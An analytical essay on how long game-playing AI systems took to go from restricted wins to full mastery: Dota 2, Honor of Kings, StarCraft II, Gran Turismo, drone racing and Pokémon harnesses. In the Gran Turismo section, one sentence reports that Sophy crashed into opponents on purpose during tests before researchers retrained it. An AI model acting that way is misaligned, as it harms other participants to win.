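With 17 heroes, there are 19,448 ways to choose the ten in a match and 252 ways to split them into two teams of five, which gives 4,900,896 line-ups. Irpan's count of 9.8 million is twice as large because he multiplies by an extra factor of two after assigning heroes to teams. OpenAI's figure of 11 million for 18 heroes matches the calculation without that factor.

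| Heroes in the pool | Where it applies | Possible line-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | OpenAI Five against OG | 4.9 million |
| 18 | OpenAI Five in August 2018 | 11 million |
| 25 | OpenAI's largest attempt | 824 million |
| 40 | Tencent's tests in 2020 | 214 billion |
| 101 | all of Honor of Kings in October 2020 | 4.8 quadrillion |
| 117 | all of Dota 2 in April 2019 | 22 quadrillion |

OpenAI Five's drafting method cannot be used with a large pool of heroes. If a computer took a thousandth of a second to judge each possible line-up, it would need about three hours for 18 heroes, nearly seven years for 40 and about 700,000 years for 117.

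Larger hero pools reduce how often a program can practise each line-up. At 45 minutes a game, 45,000 years of Dota is about 526 million games. That is enough to play every line-up from a pool of 17 heroes about 100 times, but too few to play every line-up from a pool of 25 once. With 117 heroes, the program would play about one line-up in 43 million.

This count makes the full game look harder than it is, because a neural network can carry skills from one line-up to another, just as a human who knows how to play Sniper doesn't start again whenever a teammate changes hero. The difficulty depends on how much training time each added hero requires, and OpenAI got very different results in its two attempts to find out.

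### Eighty heroes in a test, 25 in practice

OpenAI saw very little slowdown in training as the pool grew from 5 heroes to 18, and it expected the same with more heroes. After The International it spent several weeks training with pools of up to 25, but the program reached only about the 95th percentile of players. It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level by April, so OpenAI went back to the smaller pool. The company had not had time to investigate why progress was slow. It suggested that the network might be too small, that a larger pool might need better-matched practice games, or that the new heroes might need more time to catch up with those the program had already mastered.

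Berner and colleagues give more encouraging evidence in an appendix. They trained programs with hero pools of different sizes and measured how fast each reached a given rating. With 80 heroes, training ran at about 0.8 times the speed it had with 17. They estimate that a program with 80 heroes would need about 20% more training to become as strong, though 0.8 times the speed implies 25% more. OpenAI trained only one program from scratch at full scale, which took two months, so the extra heroes would add about two weeks.

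That estimate is probably too optimistic. The test games used only five heroes, regardless of how many the program had trained on. The experiment therefore measured how much 75 additional heroes slowed learning to play those five, not how well the program played the others. It also covered only the very early stages of training, well below professional level.

However, the attempt with 25 heroes probably made the problem look worse than it was, because OpenAI was adding heroes to a program that had already trained for months with a smaller pool. This approach seems to have held the program back, since a version trained from scratch with about a fifth of the computing power beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. Starting again with 25 heroes might well have worked better, but OpenAI had a match date to meet.

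Neither result shows whether OpenAI could have mastered the full pool. Irpan doubted at the time that the company would try, since it had no more public events planned and a full pool would have required more computing power and a new way to draft. OpenAI is not known to have played professionals with a larger pool afterwards, and no other group has published a win over professional teams with all of Dota 2's heroes. Dota 2 is therefore an open case on all three finish lines. Its lag, counted from Dendi's defeat, had passed nine years and three months by December 2026.

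### Forty heroes in Honor of Kings

Tencent's researchers tried to solve the problem that had stopped OpenAI. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* first tests the simple method of picking heroes at random in every practice game from the start. With 20 heroes, this worked after 192 hours of training. With 40, the program was still about 400 Elo points below the target after 480 hours, which means it would win about 9% of its games against a program at that level.

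This also counts against OpenAI's estimate that 80 heroes would take little extra time, because Tencent used much the same method. The comparison isn't exact, though, because Tencent's network had 17 million parameters to OpenAI Five's 159 million, and it trained on 320 GPUs, while OpenAI used up to 1,536. A larger network might have coped better with random line-ups.

Tencent got past the problem by changing the order in which the program learned, an approach that researchers call a curriculum:

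1. It split the 40 heroes into four groups of ten. Within each group it formed two fixed teams that were about equally strong, judging by records of human games. A separate small network learned each of these match-ups by self-play. This took 144 hours.
2. It combined the four networks into one larger network, a process called distillation. The larger network played the same fixed match-ups. At each moment it learned to copy the action probabilities of the network that had specialised in that match-up, along with its estimate of who was winning. This took 48 hours, and the result was slightly weaker than the specialists.
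3. The combined network continued with self-play, now with random line-ups from all 40 heroes. This took another 144 hours.

The whole process took 336 hours, or two weeks. Practice games were useful from the start because each small network had to learn only one match-up, and the combined network could already play every hero before it faced unfamiliar combinations.

Drafting needed a separate method because a computer can't check all 214 billion possible line-ups. The researchers had the trained program play 30 million matches against itself, then used the results to train a small network to predict the winner from the ten heroes alone. Next, they simulated millions of drafts and trained a second network to estimate, from a half-finished draft, what the first network would predict for the final line-up. In a real draft, the program tried out picks and replies using Monte Carlo tree search,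 the method behind the stronger Go programs. It scored each position with the second network instead of playing the draft out to the end.

In games between copies of the program, the side using this drafting method won 86% of the time against random picks and 68% against a side that always took the available hero with the highest win rate. The 68% win rate is equivalent to a lead of about 130 Elo points, so a good draft gives a real advantage even when both sides play equally well afterwards.

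Between February and April 2020, the program played 42 matches against current professional teams and won 40 of them, or 95.2%. With so few matches, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 99%. The professionals could choose any of the 40 heroes, and Tencent encouraged them to use their best ones and try different strategies. Unlike in OpenAI's games, there were no item bans. The program performed about 80 actions a minute, the same as top players, and took 193 milliseconds to respond. It still got its information directly from the game rather than from a screen.

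In the first five days of May, Tencent let the public play against the program, but only people at about the game's highest rank. The program won 97.7% of 642,047 matches. This was a much harder test than OpenAI's, which was open to anyone, so the slightly lower win rate doesn't mean that Tencent's program was weaker. It still lost almost 15,000 matches, and it is hard to say how close it was to line C without knowing whether those losses were scattered or came from a few people who repeated the same trick.

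### Did anyone play with every hero?

The program that beat the professionals at Honor of Kings used about 40 of the 101 heroes the game had in October 2020. Tencent's researchers were already training a version with all the heroes by then.

The published training times allow a rough estimate of how long training with 101 heroes should have taken. Going from 20 heroes to 40 multiplied the number of line-ups by about 4,600 but the training time by only 2.3, from 144 hours to 336. If the total kept growing at the same rate, 101 heroes would take about six weeks on the same hardware. Estimating each training phase separately gives a more cautious figure of about 12 weeks, because the last phase grew sixfold, from 24 hours to 144. Two data points aren't enough to tell which estimate is closer, and the method could also have stopped working somewhere above 40 heroes. But either training time would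 have been feasible for a company whose computers could run six or seven such experiments at once.

So the hero restriction in Honor of Kings may well have been lifted soon after the 2020 tests. The 42 professional matches don't establish this or show how a program using the full hero pool would do against the best teams. Leaving the game's lag undated is safer than counting it as an open case.

Even if Tencent did achieve unrestricted mastery of its own MOBA, that wouldn't show that an AI had done the same in Dota 2. The two games are similar, but their heroes, items and maps differ, and each program was trained only on its own game. Tencent's researchers argue that their method would work for other MOBAs, but as far as the public record shows, nobody has tested that on Dota 2 against professionals.

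### The League of Legends challenge

League of Legends, the other leading MOBA, has more than 160 playable characters. In November 2025 Elon Musk said he wanted Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, to beat the best human team in 2026. lolnow.gg's *Elon Musk wants Grok 5 to play against the “best human team”* (2025) reports that T1, who had just won their third world championship in a row, replied, "We are ready, R U?" TweakTown's *Elon Musk challenges the best League of Legends team to vs Grok, they accept* says Riot Games, the game's developer, had also shown interest.

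Musk's conditions would have removed some of the help that earlier programs had. Grok was to watch the screen through a camera instead of receiving a list of exact values, and to react no faster than a person. If both teams could also choose from the full list of characters, the match would have been much fairer than the one against OG.

It would also have been a different kind of test, because OpenAI Five and Tencent's program each trained on only one game, while Grok is a general-purpose language model. It may have learned a lot about League of Legends strategy from text, but it would have to act several times a second for half an hour or more and coordinate five characters.

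There was no public report of a match between Grok and the world champions by early December 2026. Such a match would have drawn a lot of attention, so it almost certainly hadn't taken place.

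## Did AI master StarCraft II under human conditions?

DeepMind got further with StarCraft II than OpenAI did with Dota 2. It had lifted nearly all the restrictions less than a year after its program AlphaStar first beat professionals. But AlphaStar never played a formal match against a world champion, so people still disagree about whether it mastered the game.

Professional StarCraft II matches are one-on-one. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, which gather resources for buildings and fighting units. A player loses when all their buildings are destroyed, and games usually last about ten minutes. Players can see enemy forces only near their own units, so both have to scout.

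Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. This makes six possible match-ups, according to The Escapist. Most professionals specialise in one race but have to know how to fight all three. No single army is best, because most units are strong against some enemies and weak against others.

A human player sees one part of the map in detail at a time, through a movable camera, and the whole map in a small overview. Players measure their speed in actions per minute (APM), which counts commands such as selecting a unit or ordering an attack, but not camera movements. Professionals often average more than 300 APM. Speed matters most in battle, because a player who pulls back each damaged unit just before it dies can beat a larger army.

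### Ten wins in December 2018

AlphaStar beat its first professional opponent, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, 5–0 on 12 December 2018. Wünsch normally plays Zerg, but AlphaStar had learned to play only Protoss against Protoss, so he had to play Protoss too. Synced (2019) reports that he prepared with about a hundred games and rated his own Protoss play as "not pro level".

A week later AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. This was a much better test, because MaNa specialised in Protoss. DeepMind's announcement of the matches, *AlphaStar* (2019), ranks him among the ten strongest Protoss players. Korzekwa (2020) puts him at about 13th in that year's championship circuit.

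By the test in section one, the matches had several restrictions, although DeepMind said they took place "without any game restrictions". All ten games used one map and one of the six match-ups. AlphaStar had trained only on that map, and when DeepMind accidentally ran its agents on other maps, they played decently but less well. AlphaStar could also see every visible unit at once, without moving a camera.

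After the matches, DeepMind trained a version that had to move a camera. It was almost as strong as the full-view version on the company's internal ratings, but MaNa beat it live on 24 January 2019 by repeatedly raiding its base from a flying transport. According to a reader's comment on Korzekwa's article, AlphaStar could have stopped the raids by building one Phoenix, a unit that shoots down aircraft. Instead, it chased the transport with three Oracles, which can't attack aircraft.

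The camera version's short training probably explains part of its loss. Korzekwa calculates that agents with about that much training had lost 94% of their games against the ones that beat MaNa. However, the winning agents may have had the same weakness, which MaNa had not found in his first five games.

### How a speed cap allowed superhuman bursts

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won by making better decisions, not by clicking faster. The AI averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. Five days after the broadcast, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was so high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

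AlphaStar could do this because its caps applied to periods of at least five seconds:

| Period | Cap in actions per minute | Actions allowed in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

AlphaStar could use all 50 actions in the first second, a rate of 3,000 APM, and then wait for four. Slashdot's *Can DeepMind's AI Really Beat Human Starcraft II Champions?* quotes Ars Technica making the same point, with another example of 15 actions a second for three seconds. AlphaStar could therefore keep a modest average by doing little during quiet periods and still control its army far faster than a person could.

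Human APM averages are also misleading, because many human actions achieve nothing. Korzekwa found that in the second game between MaNa and AlphaStar, MaNa's fastest five seconds (615 APM) came early on, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building. AlphaStar's fastest five seconds (495 APM) came in a battle. Another professional, Joona "Serral" Sotala, reached 600 APM partly by repeating one command many times, which a player can do by holding down a key.

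Korzekwa therefore compared speeds in combat, using 15 replays of professional games. He could not say with confidence that any human had passed 400–450 APM while fighting, and one player won with a combat peak of only 215. In its five wins over MaNa, AlphaStar exceeded 400 APM for five seconds on 14 occasions. Korzekwa decided by eye which actions belonged to a battle and says he is not an expert player, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

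Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues at DeepMind note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that Blizzard designed the game around human limits, so removing those limits changes the game. For example, a Protoss unit called the Stalker can teleport a short distance. A human can save a few damaged Stalkers this way, but a program that saves nearly all of them has a much stronger unit than the designers intended. AlphaStar won one of its games against MaNa largely by controlling groups of Stalkers on several sides of his army at once.

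Aleksi Pietikäinen, a blogger quoted by Boing Boing, suggested that DeepMind couldn't set a tighter cap. AlphaStar had first learned by imitating human games, so it had probably copied the human habit of useless clicking and would have wasted much of its allowance under a strict cap. This was a reasonable guess, but the next version of AlphaStar played well under a much stricter cap.

People who wanted a fairer match had different goals. Korzekwa cares about whether a program makes better decisions, since everyone already knows that computers are fast. A cap below human speed would suit that goal best, because nobody could then attribute a win to faster clicking. Someone who only wants to know whether a program can play as a professional does would set the cap at human speed, which is hard to define because a person's speed depends so much on what they are doing. DeepMind took the second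 approach and asked professionals where to set the limits.

### The version that played on the public ladder

In July 2019 Blizzard announced that AlphaStar would play anonymously on the European ladder, the game's public ranking, against players who had opted in. The new AlphaStar played all three races, with a separate neural network for each, and had to move a camera. It could take at most 22 actions every five seconds, down from 50, and camera movements now counted toward that limit.

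The two caps may not count actions in the same way. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October announcement, explains that one action could combine selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game would count as up to three. So 22 actions every five seconds is 264 a minute by DeepMind's count and up to 792 by the game's. AlphaStar could still bunch its actions, but in much smaller bursts. TLO, who had advised on the limits, said its control was excellent without feeling superhuman, but he co-authored the paper, so he was not an independent judge.

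DeepMind also changed the training. Each network first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games, and this alone put it above 84% of ranked humans. It then improved by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to wins.

Ordinary self-play works badly in StarCraft II because a program can learn to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat older ones. DeepMind instead trained its agents against a league of opponents. Three main agents, one for each race, learned to beat every player in the league. Other agents, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. DeepMind regularly saved frozen copies of all these agents as future opponents, and the league grew to almost 900 players over 44 days.

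The main agents spent half their games on frozen opponents that they found difficult. If an agent beat an opponent with probability x, DeepMind gave that opponent a weight of

(1 − x)^p

where a larger p concentrates practice on the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 2 and there are three opponents, which the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent meets the hardest one in about 71% of these games and the easiest in about 1%.

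The league reduced the rock-paper-scissors problem. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million cycles in which A usually beat B, B beat C and C beat A, with at least one exploiter involved, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The main agents were therefore consistent against each other, but the counts don't measure how they would do against human strategies that no agent in the league had discovered.

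### Above 99.8% of players

The final version played 30 ladder games with each race. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that it won 61 of the 90. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 active players on the European server.

DeepMind kept the games anonymous so that opponents would play normally. In an earlier round, anonymity failed after 50 games, when players noticed three accounts that had each played exactly the same number of games, so DeepMind spread the final games over several accounts.

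The table shows the final ratings on the ladder's scale, which works like Elo. The third column shows how often AlphaStar would beat TLO, estimated with a formula that Blizzard gave DeepMind. TLO's rating was 6,334, based on his recent ladder games. The last two columns compare speeds, with AlphaStar's figure first and the humans' second. The last column gives the speeds reached or exceeded in the fastest 0.1% of moments.

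| Race | AlphaStar's rating | Chance of beating TLO | Average APM | APM in the fastest 0.1% of moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 46% | 205 v. 234 | 537 v. 907 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 31% | 200 v. 260 | 554 v. 789 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 19% | 259 v. 317 | 823 v. 1,663 |

AlphaStar was slower than the humans on both measures. Since human peaks mostly come outside battles, this doesn't fully settle whether it was also slower in combat. But Korzekwa also looked at replays from accounts that players had identified as AlphaStar, and their APM peaked at only about 380, outside combat. The complaint about speed is therefore much weaker for this version than for the one that beat MaNa.

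AlphaStar's ladder ratings were still far below the top. It had beaten TLO 5–0 when he was playing an unfamiliar race, but its rating with Protoss, its best race, would have made it a slight underdog against him. A player rated 7,000 would have beaten it about 90% of the time. With only 30 games per race, each rating has a standard error of roughly 130 points, which is too small to explain the gap between AlphaStar and a player at that level.

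AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players on the European server, which left about 180 people ahead of it. Most of the best Korean professionals played on other servers, and only Koreans had won the game's World Championship Series until Serral did in 2018.

Ladder opponents also couldn't prepare for AlphaStar, because they didn't know whom they were facing and usually played it only once. Professionals, by contrast, play series of several games and adapt between them. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not directly measure whether people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

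There were signs that strong players could still beat AlphaStar. Korzekwa describes ladder games in which it walled itself into its own base, crowded its units into a dangerous bottleneck, or stuck with a plan that wasn't working. The streamer Lowko, who played in the league below Grandmaster, beat an account that he later concluded was AlphaStar. MaNa said in October that he could still spot weaknesses. StarCraft AI researcher Dave Churchill told Nature that AlphaStar was the strongest program yet but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

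### The match against Serral

Mamiit (2019), in *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*, reports that visitors to Blizzard's convention on 1–2 November could play against AlphaStar in an arcade area. The champion Serral also played it, and lost a best-of-five series according to the forum post *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"*.

The match against Serral is the best evidence that AlphaStar could beat the strongest humans, but it is weak. No official report appears to give the maps, AlphaStar's races and speed limits, or whether Serral had his own keyboard and mouse, all of which matter a great deal at this level. If Serral's true rating was about 7,000, the October version of AlphaStar would have had about a 1% chance of winning a best-of-five against him. So either AlphaStar had improved a lot within weeks, the setting helped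 it, or its ladder rating was too low.

Before the convention, a user in the forum thread *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019) wrote that Serral had already beaten AlphaStar when it played Terran, but nobody in the thread confirmed this. According to the post about superhuman performance, people can reliably beat even the convention version with tactics aimed at its weaknesses, though it would win if they played normally.

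DeepMind considered the StarCraft II challenge complete and moved on without a formal rematch. Other groups kept working on the game. In 2020 StarCraft Commander, a program from the Chinese company inspir.ai, beat top professionals at a live event after training with about a tenth of AlphaStar's computing power. Its opponents did not include the world champion.

Hobbyists' programs have mostly competed against each other, and many rely on speeds that no human could match. Language models started from a much lower level. In 2023, language models given a text version of the game, with scripts to handle the fighting, beat the built-in opponent at the fifth of its ten difficulty levels. Models have improved so much since then that this result is weak evidence of what they could do in 2026.

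### Were the finish lines met?

The case that AlphaStar reached line A (beating a champion under standard rules) depends on its match against Serral, who had won the world championship a year earlier and so is a fair stand-in for a reigning champion. By then AlphaStar had learned all three races and played with a camera view and a human-like speed limit. If that match counts, AlphaStar reached line A less than 11 months after it first beat TLO.

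The case against is stronger, because nobody has shown that the arcade match followed standard rules. AlphaStar played its 90 ladder games under well-documented conditions, but its rating was below that of TLO, who was not among the very best players. The 10–0 record from 2018 doesn't support the case for mastery because those games were heavily restricted. StarCraft II is therefore an open case on line A, although it is a much closer call than Dota 2.

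Line B (a repeated result with no help left) is easier to judge. AlphaStar falls short of it mainly because no program has a documented win over a world champion under standard rules, let alone two. AlphaStar also still had some help. The game gave it a list of units and their properties, including details that humans have to remember or work out, such as a visible enemy's armour upgrades. It could also select its own units anywhere on the map and, outside its camera view, aim more precisely than a human could. TLO thought it made little use of these advantages, so they may not have mattered much. DeepMind can argue that it had removed every important restriction, and that 90 games are more convincing than one short match.

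By December 2026 the lag on both lines was almost eight years. A program capable of winning might have taken less time to build. DeepMind stopped developing AlphaStar while it was still improving, and champions have since had few chances to play a program under agreed conditions.

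## Are the lags shorter in recent cases?

Chess and Go programs took about eight years to go from a first restricted win to line A (a match win over a champion). In two cases that began after 2020, the comparable steps took 111 days (simulated car racing) and just under three years (drone racing). However, both games still have restrictions, and the first of these steps was small.

### Gran Turismo, from solo laps to team races

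Gran Turismo is a series of realistic racing games for the PlayStation. Sony AI, a research company within Sony, trained a program called Gran Turismo Sophy to play it by trial and error. On 2 July 2021, three of the world's best players tried to beat Sophy's lap times, each on a different track. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) report in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that Sophy won all three contests, although the humans could see a "ghost" of its car as they drove. The margins ranged from 0.2 seconds on a 114-second lap to 1.8 seconds on a 195-second lap.

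Racing is much harder than driving alone, and Sophy lost a team event on the same day. Four copies of it raced four leading Japanese players on the same three tracks, and the humans won 86–70. Points ranged from 10 for first place to 1 for eighth, and the final race counted double.

Racing against other cars caused problems that fast driving alone didn't solve. Self-play, in which Sophy raced only copies of itself, worked badly because humans sometimes brake a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would, and Sophy would then hit the car in front and receive a penalty. Sony AI therefore added older versions of Sophy and the game's slower built-in drivers to the training races. Some useful situations were also too rare to learn from, such as using the low air resistance behind another car to overtake on a long straight. A retired competitive player helped the researchers identify these situations,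 which they then set up in training.

Racing etiquette was harder, because human stewards judge collisions case by case. A week before the July event, tests showed Sophy crashing into opponents on purpose, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026). The researchers retrained it in the remaining week. For the final races they penalised it for every collision, whoever was at fault.

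On 21 October 2021, an improved Sophy beat the same people 104–52 in a rematch with the same cars and tracks. It took first and second place in all three races. If all finishing orders were equally likely, a given team would do that in about one of every 100 three-race events.

The setup helped Sophy. The game gave it the exact position, speed and acceleration of every nearby car, and a map of about the next six seconds of road. Each version also specialised in one type of car on one track, as Scientific American reported. Its reactions probably mattered less, since it made ten decisions a second and Wurman and colleagues found no substantial gain from making more. But unlike human players, it couldn't change gear or adjust the brake balance.

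Sophy won without much race strategy. It overtook at the first chance on a straight, sometimes leaving the other driver enough room to overtake it again. It also took risks to pass drivers who were about to slow down for a penalty anyway.

### From four cars to more than 500

Sony then put Sophy into the commercial game, Gran Turismo 7, which gives an unusually clear record of a restriction being lifted in steps.

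| Date | Version | Cars | Tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | match against professionals | 3 | 3 |
| February 2023 | first public release | 4 | 4 |
| November 2023 | Sophy 2.0 | 340 | 9 |
| March 2025 | Sophy 2.1 | over 500 | 19 |
| July 2025 | game update | over 500 | 22 |

After an update on 15 October 2026, the full game had over 580 cars and 122 track layouts at 42 locations, according to its website (Gran Turismo, 2026). If Sophy can drive one layout at each supported track, it covers most of the cars but under a fifth of the layouts. Sophy 3.0, released in December 2025, races only in a paid add-on with 50 events. Gran Turismo has announced a further version for December 2026 (*Announcing Free 'Spec IV' Major Update*, 2026).

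Cars were the easier half of the problem. Sony AI's Kaushik Subramanian explains in GTPlanet's *How Sophy 2.0 is Different, and What Comes Next* that the early Sophy drove badly in any car it had not trained on. Training it on one car took about ten days, so training a separate version for each of 300 cars, one after another, would have taken about eight years. The researchers instead trained one network on many cars and gave it facts about each one, such as its weight and drivetrain (which wheels the engine turns). After two weeks, it could drive 200 cars. Sony AI also reports that the network did better when it received these fixed facts through a separate channel from the fast-changing race data.

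This is a much better result than OpenAI got when it enlarged its hero pool in Dota 2. But cars differ less than heroes do, and a driver doesn't have to combine the abilities of ten of them.

Sophy added tracks more slowly, gaining 13 in the 20 months to July 2025, or about eight a year. At that rate the remaining 100 layouts would take more than 12 years, but Sony chose the pace to suit its game updates, so the rate is weak evidence of what the method could do.

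The versions with many cars were also weaker on purpose. Subramanian said that Sophy 2.0 was "not superhuman, and that was the intention", since Sony wanted ordinary players to enjoy racing it. The version in the game makes mistakes, and in most modes of the 2023 release, Sony AI gave human players the faster cars. The version that handles hundreds of cars has no published match win over professionals, whom an earlier version beat when it handled three pairs of car and track.

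Longer races also remain a gap in Sophy's mastery. At the game's world finals in Amsterdam, Sony AI showed a version trained to manage tyre wear and fuel, but its researchers told GTPlanet that long races and race strategy still posed research problems (*Gran Turismo Sophy Learns Tire Management and Fuel Consumption*).

Sony AI has gone further in removing the exact game data. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that drives from a camera view and the car's own sensors. It used the exact data only during training, and it beat the best human lap times when driving alone on the track. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) extended this to races, where the program finished first against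 19 opponents in three test scenarios, even from the back of the grid. The opponents were the game's built-in drivers, so "champion-level" in the title is based on comparisons with earlier programs, not on races against champions.

The lag for Gran Turismo therefore depends heavily on how the full game is defined. If a short team race on three known tracks counts as the full game, Sophy reached line A 111 days after its solo wins. If the full game means any car on any track, with tyre wear and fuel, the case was still open in December 2026, after more than five years and five months. The second definition is closer to the one used for Dota 2, where a limited hero pool was enough to keep the case open.

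### Drones, from a hangar to a public contest

Drone-racing pilots steer small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. At a 2019 competition for autonomous drones, the two best entries took almost twice as long as a professional pilot to finish the course.

A University of Zurich team closed that gap with a drone called Swift. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes races over three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. Swift won five of nine races against a former Drone Racing League world champion, four of seven against a two-time winner of another international cup and six of nine against a three-time Swiss champion. The University of Zurich dates the races to June 2022, 14 months before the paper, so the lag starts then.

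Fifteen wins in 25 races is weak evidence that Swift was better, because an equally good racer would do at least as well about one time in five. A better sign is that its fastest race was half a second quicker than any human's. Of its ten losses, four came after hitting the other drone, four after hitting a gate, and only two from being slower.

Both sides flew drones of the same weight, shape and power, and the pilots had a week to practise. Swift still had some advantages:

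- It trained in a simulator that the researchers had corrected with measurements from the same track. Cameras around the track had recorded the drone's exact position while it flew.
- It responded to what it saw in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for an expert pilot, and took off 120 milliseconds sooner on average.
- An onboard sensor measured its accelerations, which pilots on the ground can't feel.

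The pilots had one technical advantage, cameras that refreshed four times as often as Swift's. They could also keep flying after a crash, which Swift had never learned to do. Swift could fail if the lighting changed, because it relied on the track looking as it had in training. The most important restriction was therefore that Swift raced on a familiar track under constant conditions.

At a contest in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the organisers, not the researchers, designed the track and the drones, according to TU Delft (2025), the Dutch university whose team won. The team's program won the contest for autonomous drones and then a knockout against human pilots, beating three former world champions of the Drone Champions League. Its drone had one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor, with no GPS or external tracking. According to 科技日报's *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里* (2026), a small neural network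 on the drone sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second, without the usual intermediate steps.

This test was much harder than Zurich's and came two years and ten months later. The paper on the winning drone did not appear until October 2026, when it led to new headlines such as *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026). These headlines were about the earlier win, though they could easily be mistaken for news of another. In the meantime, a human champion had beaten an autonomous drone.

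Minchan Kim beat a drone from TII Racing, a team from an Abu Dhabi research institute, at the second Abu Dhabi championship on 21–22 January 2026. Fast Company Middle East's *Abu Dhabi Drone Championship highlights advances in autonomous flight* calls Kim the world champion. DRONELIFE (2026) reports that the best-of-nine match was tied at 4–4 when the drone hit a gate in the last race and couldn't recover. TII Racing had recorded the fastest autonomous lap at the event, so it was a strong entry, but it wasn't the Delft program that had won in 2025.

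A 5–4 score is too close to show which racer was better, but it does show that autonomous drones were not reliably ahead of the best pilot in early 2026. The sequence resembles the drawn chess matches that followed Deep Blue's win. Drone racing reached line A in April 2025 if three former champions are equivalent to a reigning one, which seems reasonable but generous. It has not reached line B (a repeated result with no help left) after at least four years and five months.

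A newer contest, the AI Grand Prix, can't settle this. Its organisers planned the final for November 2026 in Ohio, but the rules bar human pilots, according to DRONELIFE. The organisers also promise an indoor course with consistent lighting, one of the conditions that Swift depended on.

### Language models and the help they get

Sophy and the drones each trained for a single task. General-purpose language models start with broad knowledge, and their main restriction is the harness, the software that gives a model tools, notes or data read from the game.

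The best-known example is Pokémon Red and its twin Pokémon Blue, in which a player explores a world, collects creatures and fights turn-based battles. Children finish these games in a few dozen hours. Finishing them doesn't involve beating strong players, so Pokémon can't have a lag in the sense used for chess or Go. We can still track how much help models needed at different dates.

In February 2025 Anthropic began a public stream of its model Claude playing Pokémon Red. The harness gave Claude screenshots, a way to press buttons, a file for notes and a tool that walked the character to a chosen spot on the screen. In Anthropic's tests, Claude had won three of the game's eight badges.

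Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in early May 2025 with a more helpful harness, written by an independent developer. The harness read the game's memory and described the situation in text, so the model didn't have to rely only on the picture. It also kept a map of explored areas and could hand difficult routes and boulder puzzles to separate copies of the model with their own instructions. The developer changed the harness during the run, which took about 813 hours. A second run, during which the harness didn't change, took about half as long.

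A better model can do more with similar help. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, almost two thirds fewer than the 18,184 its o3 model had needed with much the same harness. The two models were released about four months apart.

The date of the first completion with little or no harness is uncertain, partly because every run needs some harness. Software has to turn the screen into input and the model's answers into button presses. A game this long also produces far more text than fits in a model's context, so somebody has to decide how the model stores its notes. It is therefore better not to give a figure for the lag after Gemini's assisted completion.

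Comparing one model with and without a harness shows more clearly how much the harness helps. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of reasoning, did this for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games released in March 2026. The games come with no instructions, and the models have not seen them before, whereas many written guides to Pokémon are online. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% both ways.

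So a harness can supply nearly all of a model's success at one game and contribute nothing at the next. Any completion that relied on a harness therefore calls for caution, because the harness may contain its developer's understanding of that particular game.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its games, while the leading models scored below 1%. Later models have improved a great deal. The scoring makes the gap look larger than a count of solved games would, because it squares the ratio of human to AI actions. A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person to finish a level earns only 1% for it. Since the games are turn-based, they don't test quick reactions, which Grok would have needed for its League of Legends challenge.

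### Why the recent lags look short

| Case | Start | End | Finish line | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Turismo, three known cars and tracks | 2 July 2021 | 21 October 2021 | A | 111 days |
| Gran Turismo, full game | 2 July 2021 | open | A | at least 5 years 5 months |
| Drone racing, against former champions | June 2022 | April 2025 | A | 2 years 10 months |
| Drone racing, repeated win | June 2022 | open | B | at least 4 years 5 months |
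| Pokémon, first completion with a harness | May 2025 | undated | none applies | – |

The lag was only 111 days mainly because the restriction was smaller. Between July and October 2021 the cars, tracks, opponents and data feed stayed the same, and the only restriction removed was driving alone. Poker's quick move from two players to six fits this pattern.

The drones are better evidence of faster progress. The track, hardware, sensors and team all changed between the Zurich and Abu Dhabi races. Sophy's 200 cars in two weeks also look like a gain in how well one network can cover many variants of a task. But neither result shows that programs now reach reliable superiority sooner, as Kim's win makes clear.

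The choice of cases also makes recent lags look short. Any case that began in 2021 or later and had closed by December 2026 must have a lag of less than six years, however fast progress is. In August 2013, five years and five months after MoGo's first win on the small board, Go was still an open case, with the handicap stuck at four stones.

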